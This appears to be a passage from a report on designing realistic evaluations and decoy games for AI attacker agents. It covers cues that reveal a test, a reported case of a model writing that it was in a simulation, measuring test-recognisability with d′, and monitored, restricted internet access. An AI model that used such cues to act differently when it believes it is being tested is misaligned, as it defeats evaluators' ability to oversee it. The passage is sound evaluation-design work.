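These precautions can make a test easier to recognise. A network with no outside connection, no ordinary staff and a page of rules about scope doesn't look much like a company's. Web addresses ending in ".example", which nobody can register, are the safest choice for a fictional target but also an obvious clue. AISI had allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it.

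How much the signs of a test matter depends on the question. They may largely cancel out when a designer compares how many attacks two decoys attract, because they are the same in both conditions. They are a bigger problem for estimating how often real AI attackers fall for decoys, and probably the biggest for finding out whether a model is inclined to deceive when it believes the consequences are real.

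However, connecting a test to the real internet adds danger without reliably making the test more believable. The models in Anthropic's incidents were connected to it, and Mythos 5 still wrote that it was in a simulation.

A better approach is to add realism inside the sandbox, with local copies of software packages, recorded web pages and simulated employees who send messages. Anthropic notes that a language model usually writes those messages, so the tested model may recognise the style. The designer could measure how recognisable the game is by showing a fresh copy of the model 100 excerpts from the game's logs and 100 from real networks, and asking which come from a test. If it labels 70% of the game's excerpts and 30% of the real ones as tests, d′ is about 1.05. The designer can then change one feature at a time and see which changes lower d′.

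Some tests may still require a live internet connection, such as tests of how an agent uses newly published information about a weakness. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is building finer controls into its simulated networks. A deception game could give agents read-only access to a few named sites, with a monitor that blocks anything else in real time. Agents could still find published solutions on those sites, so the designer would also have to check the logs for contamination.
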